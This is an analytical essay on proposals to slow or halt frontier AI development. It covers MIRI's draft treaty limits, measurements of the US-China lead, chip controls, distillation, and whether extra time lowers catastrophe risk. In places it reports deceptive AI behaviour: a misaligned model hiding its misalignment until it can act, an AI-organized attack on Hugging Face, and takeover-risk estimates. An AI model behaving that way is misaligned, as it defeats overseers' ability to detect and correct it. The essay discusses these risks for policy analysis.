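The signatories agree on little else. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Prince Harry signed too, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

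The institute also commissioned a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow, because some of the 95% might accept a regulated race.

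Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought any reasonable version would have little effect on AI development for the next few years. That helps explain why such different people could sign.

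But nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a working ban has to cover some of the steps toward it. If superintelligence is only a few years away, those steps may include training runs that companies are planning now. The statement also doesn't specify who would measure the scientific consensus or how much public support would be enough. In September 2026, after world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint, the institute's director asked for "practical solutions" in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026).

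### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues have drafted a fifteen-article agreement as an example for negotiators. They admit that many of its numbers are guesses.

Article I commits the members not to develop superintelligence or let anyone do so on their territory. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

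Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. At first the United States and China are its only members, and both must agree to every decision. A technical body does the daily work, and its director can change the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a delicate case because China claims it. Under the proposal, Taiwan would follow the rules without formally joining, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

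The United States would give up its technological lead under the draft, as its authors concede, so the draft is as hard to sell to Johnson and Bessent as Plan A. China would gain a veto over American frontier training, which is a much better offer for China than second place under Amodei's plan.

The same veto makes the agreement harder to enforce. Article X allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, but the council must approve each one, so China could apparently block an inspection in China. Under Article XI, which covers disputes, either country could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. Blocking either one would look suspicious, but the other country would have to act alone.

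Neither government is ready to sign an agreement to halt development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two countries would later notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. MIRI responds to the objection that governments lack the will by saying that this is true of many policies until it suddenly changes.

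### The limits on training runs and chips

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they take, and clusters of connected chips by comparison with the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit on cluster size by accident.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free of reports and approval |
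| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |
| Owning chips equal to 16 H100s or fewer | No registration |
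| Owning a cluster equal to more than 16 H100s | The owner must register it and keep it in a monitored facility |

The limits in Articles IV and V are very low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the maximum the agreement would allow to train its V3 model, and OpenAI used more than ten times the maximum for GPT-4, the ceiling in the 2023 letter. The authors would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also cites uncertainty about how much computation a dangerous model would take.

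Countries have accepted arms limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of warships. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher uses such precedents to show that the proposal isn't crazy, but warns against concluding that it would be easy.

To see how the limits work, suppose a university lab owns 64 H100s and wants to spend 30 days training a general-purpose language model from scratch. Its cluster is over the limit of 16, so the lab must register it. The lab would still own the chips but might have to move them to a larger data center and use them remotely. On the authors' assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds:

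64 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The run falls between 10²² and 10²⁴, so it would be legal if both inspectors approved it. But if the lab spent the same 30 days improving an older model, it would break the law on about the 18th day, when it passed 10²³. A startup with eight H100s would not have to register them, but it would need approval for any run longer than about two weeks. A company with 100,000 H100s could reach the legal maximum in under three hours.

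The other hardware articles keep these limits workable. Countries have 120 days to register their clusters. Under Article VI, inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data center, and the council may cap how many chips companies make. Article VII requires owners to switch off any registered chips whose use inspectors cannot check. Under Article XIII, the technical body can test new models to see whether the limits should change.

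### What people could still use, and what they would lose

People could keep using the chatbots they already have. Companies could build AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease or driving cars, and the technical body could let some of these systems exceed the training limit.

The authors admit that a halt would still sacrifice some benefits. The rapid cures that Amodei hopes for depend largely on very capable general models, which the draft forbids. Specialized tools might provide some of those cures, but probably more slowly.

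A rough calculation shows how long a halt the danger could justify. About 60 million people die each year. A 10% chance of losing all eight billion people is equivalent to 800 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of deaths at the current rate. So even if superintelligence would abolish death, a halt that removed a 10% risk could be worth a wait of up to about 13 years for people alive today. Justifying a halt of several decades would require a higher estimate of the risk, a lower estimate of the benefits, or some concern for future generations.

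The permission to keep running existing models may be out of date. In 2025, the authors thought those models were not obviously capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence much. METR has since found that help from AI made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The authors warned that once models could greatly speed up this work, governments would have to control how people ran them as well as how companies trained new ones, which would require more intrusive monitoring. An agreement signed now would probably have to restrict at least the use of today's best models for AI research.

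### Why limit research as well as chips?

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by about two-thirds each year. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that needs no registration, would take two years to reach the legal maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of progress at that rate, they could produce an equally capable model in about 27 days. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them or abandon the halt.

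Progress may be much faster than that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that efficiency recently improved by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, which would shrink those three years to between 10 and 14 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the improvement at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and stresses how uncertain all such estimates are. Single discoveries can also bring sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

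Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to train a model on scattered computers. Members may not fund, teach or publish the most dangerous work. Under Article IX, each country penalizes violations, while American and Chinese officials interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The paper considers this feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

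Epoch AI suggests that much of the progress may come from better training data, which would be hard to police. The draft's approved list of techniques covers how developers select and generate data. But people write good textbooks and worked solutions for many innocent reasons, and this material could also make the next model more capable.

The authors agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they want the rules to be as narrow as possible. They cite an American law from 1946 that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. Whether that law is constitutional is still unsettled. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An American researcher might therefore have a strong case against a ban on publishing an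 algorithm.

Critics also worry that governments would use these powers to control people. Scher and colleagues reply that a race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if superintelligence is decades away, people would live under the surveillance for years before it protected them.

### Countries that stay out

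A halt that covered only the United States and China would not last. Scher and colleagues expect that the closest developer outside the two countries would catch up in a couple of years, so the two would have to recruit other countries or keep them from catching up.

MIRI proposes incentives for joining, such as help with monitoring costs for poorer countries and access to the coalition's computers for permitted uses. Countries that refused could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could also ban imports of those countries' AI services, and researchers who moved there to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

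The chip ban is the strongest of these measures because AI chip production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines used to print them. Chips wear out, so a country outside the coalition would lose computing power over time. But a few researchers with ordinary computers could still look for better algorithms. MIRI expects they would need many years to make up for a shortage of chips. Its own estimate of 60-fold yearly gains from better algorithms is a reason to doubt that, although progress might slow once there were no new frontier models to learn from.

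### Could enforcing a halt start a war?

Article XII allows members to act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, inside or outside the coalition. They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. It would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had passed. The other members promise not to retaliate.

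Scher and colleagues argue that a government that understood the danger would attack such a project with or without an agreement, but that clear rules could deter cheating and limit the violence. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel, and the two countries' airstrikes on the program in June 2025.

But Iran had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States do, and China might retaliate against an American strike on one of its data centers even if it had promised in writing not to. A country also needs only "credible evidence" to attack, and the council reviews its decision afterwards. Such evidence can be wrong, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Article XII is therefore a plausible threat against a small country but a very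 dangerous one against China or the United States.

### When would the halt end?

Under Article XV, the agreement has no end date. A member may leave with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The authors admit that such rules are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Forcing the United States to hand over its data centers would probably be even harder.

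Article XIV provides for a review every three years but sets no criteria for lifting the restrictions. The paper suggests conditions including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the alignment methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Governments might add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

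The first condition is difficult to meet during a halt. If the hardest problems appear only in very capable systems, researchers who are barred from building such systems cannot test whether they have solved those problems. They might develop a theory good enough to convince everyone. The council could also permit a few closely supervised experiments, but these would carry some of the risk that the halt is supposed to prevent.

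Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the work goes well. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. Even if scientists agreed that it was safe to resume, either the United States or China could veto the change. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments might one day fear a secret project more than an open race, and that the halt could then collapse before anyone had solved alignment.

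## How large the American lead is, and what keeps it

If the United States slowed down and China did not, China would eventually catch up. How soon depends partly on the lead, which is how many months ago American developers were where Chinese developers are now. It also depends on catch-up time, which is how long Chinese developers would need to reach the American level if American developers stopped completely. Several organizations measure the lead, but nobody can measure catch-up time without a halt, so people have to estimate it from the factors that keep China close behind.

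### Measuring the lead in months

Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmark tests. The lead is how long it takes a Chinese model to match a score after an American model reaches it. For 2026, Epoch AI has compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries, but it leaves out any stronger model that a Chinese company keeps closed.

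The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of AI models, and the first Chinese model it tested this year was DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April (CAISI 2026). (NIST, its parent agency, now calls it CAISSI, in line with Trump's renaming of AI.) CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company, followed in July. CAISI uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate how hard each task is and how able each model is. A model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker one succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds about 91% of the time.

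Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concentrates on hacking. It tests models on 70 narrow tasks and on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps. The last row below shows its results for the narrow tasks, as reported in the newsletter Import AI (2026).

| Source | Models compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
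| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 at hacking |
| Import AI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |

The American and British institutes both found GLM-5.2's hacking skills closest to those of Claude Opus 4.6, so that result is fairly reliable. The British institute found a somewhat longer gap on the simulated networks.

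The measured American lead is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one arrives. If a Chinese model is six months behind at its release and no better one follows, China is a year behind six months later. This is one reason honest measurements can differ by several months.

CAISI and the British institute ran these tests in the spring and summer, and developers in both countries have released stronger models since. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months.

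### Why some comparisons show almost no lead

The gap looks small in comparisons that give it as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

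The size of a percentage gap depends on how hard the tests are. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics competition (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% |
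| Attacking part of the Chrome browser (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% |

Both models get nearly everything right in the mathematics competition, so that test can't be used to measure a gap. On the two hardest tests, the American model scores almost twice as high. Averaging only the first two rows would make the countries look level.

Developers can also train a model to do well on public tests. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. But on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

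The same thing happened with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 attempts at attacking Chrome's software, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

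Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten tries, which no one would have expected a month earlier from GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps. *On Kimi K3*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the model is at least four months behind the closed frontier overall, with a best guess of six. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Amodei estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. The test results fit his estimate better than they fit the claim that the lead was gone.

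AI research is the skill that matters most to a slowdown, because recursive self-improvement depends on it. None of these tests measures it directly. PortBench is probably the closest, because it involves long stretches of programming that a model can't have memorized. American models have a large lead on it.

### Unreleased models

These tests mostly cover models that developers have released, but American companies have stronger models that they use only internally. Suppose an American company typically uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company does so for one month. The American lead would then be three months longer than the gap between release dates. Outsiders don't know the actual delays, and Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

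Anthropic's decision in November to stop general release of its new frontier models will distort the measurements further. The best publicly available American models may now stop improving while the company's internal models keep getting better. China would then appear to be catching up even if it was not.

Internal models also matter more for the race than released ones, because companies use them to build the next models. If the US government wanted to give up part of its lead for safety, it would therefore need to know what models American companies have internally. Evaluators embedded in those companies could tell it. Learning the same about China would be much harder.

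### From the lead to catch-up time

Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months, which the measurements support, but it thinks China would need about twelve months to catch up if the United States halted AI development.

The estimates differ because of diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leading developers to those behind. If American developers stopped, Chinese companies would have less and less to learn from them. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) built a mathematical model with a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, both from the AI Futures Project. Both figures hold in the model only if about 81% of China's initial progress comes from diffusion.

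That very high share follows from the assumptions, and nobody has measured it. If the true share is much lower, catch-up time is closer to the six months that Scher and colleagues expect.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into homegrown ones, based on its own chips, researchers and data, and ones derived from America. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and the use of American models, both as everyday tools and as teachers. A pause would not affect China's own researchers, but Washington can do something about chips and teachers.

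### Chips and the November rule

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* says the controls have limited the compute of Chinese labs, and that the labs "talk about it all the time". Bloomberg Intelligence says the result is two styles of development, with American companies using plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance and Chinese companies building leaner models that may give up some performance.

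Chips can still reach China illegally. On 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News's "3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony" (December 2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls more simply, by renting Nvidia chips in other countries and using them over the internet. Since 19 November, a US rule has required a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." (November 2026).

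Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (November 2026). If each new Moonshot model arrived six months behind the frontier, the company would be about a year behind just before its next release at the current pace, and 18 months behind with a year between releases. Other Chinese companies would fill some of the gap, unless they had also lost access.

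That account of how much rented chips matter is plausible, but Moonshot has an interest in the rule and nobody has tested the prediction. The rule requires licenses, so its effect depends on how many the government grants. Congress was considering stricter chip controls in early December.

China is trying to replace American chips with its own, but the Dutch government does not allow ASML to export its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Chinese factories can make good chips on older machines, but this takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Ahmed lists China's still-maturing chip technology, export controls and the crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese AI companies.

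In Gan's model, if the United States halted development, a China that was six months behind but had equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. Tighter chip controls could therefore give the United States much more time. But chips already in China keep working, so new controls do more for the lead in 2028 than for the lead next spring. They also guarantee Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers more customers at home.

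### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can then learn what the other company spent much more time and compute discovering. Developers also often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms..." (September 2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In July talks with the Americans, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in "China taps US AI models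 to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026).

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. This disagreement affects the case for a slowdown. If the official is right, China would lose its main source of progress soon after American companies stopped releasing better models. Otherwise, it would slow down somewhat but still make progress.

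Kimi K3's uneven results are weak evidence that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models, as Trump's adviser Kratsios has alleged. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the model's poor hacking results fit the accusation. American companies try to block dangerous hacking requests in the models they sell, so a company that copied those models' answers would learn much less about writing attacks than about building websites. But Moonshot might also have done badly at hacking because it lacked compute or focused on skills that customers pay for.

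tilmanr and Schaeffer consider distillation the American contribution most worth tackling, because it may matter a lot and companies can do something about it. They can watch for suspicious accounts or keep their best models off the market for longer. Anthropic's release freeze does the latter, although the company's stated reason is misuse. The obvious cost is revenue, since a company that hides its best model from Moonshot also hides it from paying customers.

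Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also borrow from China, and now build products on Chinese open models.

### Open-weight models and China's own export controls

Chinese companies publish many of their best models, which partly makes up for their shortage of chips. When a company releases a model's weights, foreign data centers can run it for customers, and the company can save its own chips for other work. Open models attract customers because they can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks, according to a Mozilla executive quoted by Axios. If American companies lose much of that business, they will have less money for compute, the main thing keeping them ahead.

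American developers can study a published model too, so open release helps them keep up with any technique that Chinese developers invent. It does not reduce misuse. The British institute warns of a "persistent and irreversible risk", since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a slowdown would limit only future models.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests that Beijing allows these releases because it does not think today's frontier models pose a meaningful risk. That may change. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source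 releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until China issues a final list, according to ChinaTalk's "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (October 2026). The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim of the rules is to prevent misuse.

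The draft will probably have little effect on the American lead, because Chinese companies have more to learn from American ones than the reverse. It could hurt Chinese companies that want to run restricted models in foreign data centers, where the American remote-access rule already applies. More importantly, it would give Beijing a legal way to stop any model it judged dangerous from leaving the country.

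### How much could the United States slow down?

Suppose the lead is six months and China advances as fast as the United States has been. China would catch up in six months if all American developers stopped, in a year if they slowed to half speed, and in two years if they slowed to three-quarters speed. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would shrink the lead by a quarter if every American company copied it.

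Diffusion and unreleased American models would both lengthen these times. But the lead seems to have shrunk since 2025, which suggests that Chinese companies have recently been moving faster than American ones. A cautious government would also want to speed up again well before China caught up. It would have to notice in time that China was getting close, and measurements based on released models could come months too late.

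A slowdown by the United States alone could therefore include the waiting periods and safety cases that Amodei proposes, as long as they delay progress by months rather than years. Johnson's objection is too sweeping, because a short moratorium would reduce the American lead without ending it. But even a twelve-month delay is far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks safety research needs.

If America's allies all enforced tight controls on chips, chipmaking machines and data centers, the United States could slow down for longer before China caught up. Allies control the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, and some of them host data centers that Chinese companies rent. Beijing would see the controls as containment, however, and would have more reason to race with whatever chips it had. Slowing the allies' own developers would help less. In Epoch AI's data, a model that the French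 company Mistral released in May 2025 scored below DeepSeek's R1 from that January, so Europe has little frontier development to slow.

If China slowed down too, the length of the slowdown would not depend on the American lead, but the lead would still affect what each side gave up. If both countries capped AI capabilities slightly above those of today's best models, Chinese companies could catch up in perhaps a year, and the United States would lose its lead of several months. If the November rule works as intended and the gap widens, the United States would give up more, making a joint slowdown less attractive to it and more attractive to China.

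## Whether more time would reduce the danger

Every proposal for a slowdown assumes that people would use the extra time to make AI safer. When the first open letter asked for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei didn't see how they could. He recalls that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the day could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so slowing down to study their dangers seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

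He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities and spent it on alignment.

### What researchers could learn from today's models

Developers can now study incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which no model could have organized in 2023. METR's investigators found a likely motive in only six days. With a few more months, researchers could try to reproduce the behavior in a sealed environment, change how they train the agents, and see whether the behavior stops.

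Even if the problem did go away, researchers could not be sure they had fixed it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, worries that a very capable misaligned model might realize it was misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needed to. Researchers who corrected only the faults they could see might then produce a model that looked safe but wasn't. To rule this out, they would have to look inside the model and understand what it is doing, which they can't yet do reliably.

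Kokotajlo also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes repeat a training run with a different design. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. Expert-level AIs might finish it in a few years if they were themselves aligned. Even under Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

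Some people who have worked on alignment at the leading companies are worried too. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

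### From a 75% risk to a 40% risk

In August, Lifland and colleagues gave example numbers for what a slowdown could achieve. They suppose that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from being able to do all of a company's programming to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. They suppose that this chance would fall to about 40%, with the United States still ahead of China, if outside assessors judged the companies' safety cases and the government enforced a limit on risk.

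These numbers are the group's judgments. It gives them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. Even the lower risk is enormous, at roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. By comparison, American regulators allow an airliner a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A fixed limit on monthly risk allows more total risk the longer development takes. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%. If the rules extended development to 30 months, the same limit would allow about 60%. A regulator would have to tighten the limit as development slowed, or the slowdown could permit more danger than it prevented.

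How far the risk would fall depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model around the group's numbers that separates the danger of each step up to a stronger AI model, whose properties nobody knows yet, from the danger of continuing to use existing ones, which accumulates every month. Taking the same steps more slowly leaves the first danger unchanged and adds to the second, so a slowdown helps only if researchers use the extra time to make the steps safer.

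In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a limit of around 1% a month allows. A company that spent all its compute on safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would need a little over 17 months to get below the limit. It would have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 it can lose before a rival catches up. But if safety research were half as productive, the company would need about 34 months and miss the deadline.

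Some of the benefit doesn't require any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that moving chips from customers to safety research cuts the modeled risk from 75% to 51% without delaying new capabilities, though customers get worse service.

The AI Futures Project has since come to oppose the safety-case regime behind its 40% risk figure, at least for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the project's blog, Westover (2026) writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects assessors under commercial pressure to approve dangerous models anyway. If that is right, a safety-case regime would in practice leave the risk well above 40%.

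### Why a six-week delay gains two or three days

The project's model predicts that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better algorithms and improving existing models during the delay, then use what they learn when the training run starts in January.

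The August example assumes rules that restrain every leading American company for the whole period, which might add about a year. Anthropic postponed only one stage of work on one model. If a year of extra time lowered the risk by 35 percentage points at a steady rate, three days would lower it by about 0.3 points.

That calculation may be unfair to Anthropic, which wanted the six weeks to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. If Anthropic succeeds, the next model will be safer even if it arrives on almost the same day.

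The project's forecasts for other measures suggest that slowing the research itself matters much more than delaying a training run:

| Measure | Forecast delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait before each new model can help with AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
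| The same rule with a 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 15% cap on the share of compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and explains that the waits gain so little time because researchers keep working with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide it.

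The cap comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use that time to arrange a longer slowdown.

All these forecasts come from one group's modeling, which has recently been badly wrong. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's November report.

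### Chips that pile up during a pause

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, AI could improve faster afterward than if nobody had paused. Forethought raises this "dry tinder" objection to Plan A, but it applies to any such pause. The compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the stock of chips grew at that rate, a six-month pause would leave companies with twice as much compute, and a two-year pause with 16 times as much. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks stopping and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder, and is more open to pacing, which lets governments adjust the speed as they go.

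Kokotajlo accepts the objection. He thinks that if a deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times more compute than it would have had without a deal, so Plan A would destroy the data centers built while the deal was in force. Governments could also limit chip production during a halt, as MIRI's draft treaty allows. Either measure would be expensive, and neither seems necessary for a pause of a few months.

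The extra chips could even help if development resumed in an orderly way. In Gan's model, a company that waits a year has four times as much compute. Development that would have taken half its chips a year earlier now takes an eighth, and the company can use the rest for safety research. In one version of this plan, the modeled risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. But the plan works only if somebody makes the company keep to the old pace, since it would have the chips to go much faster. It also relies on an assumption about how productive safety research is.

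### Careful developers could lose ground

A pause that covers only some developers helps the others, who may be less careful. A rule that applied to every frontier company would solve this within the United States, but it would not stop China from catching up.

Lifland and colleagues reply that racing doesn't protect America's lead if another country can steal its AI models. American companies' security is far from good enough to keep out a foreign government, so China might get superhuman AI right after the United States built it. If the companies slowed down and improved their security, America could have a longer lead when AI became superhuman, even if its lead was shorter in the meantime. This is a good argument for a slowdown only if companies use it largely to make their models harder to steal.

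### People who would die waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse aging. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it. With it, they might live for about 1,400 years, which is the life expectancy of somebody who always has a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it immediately increases average life expectancy when:

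(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

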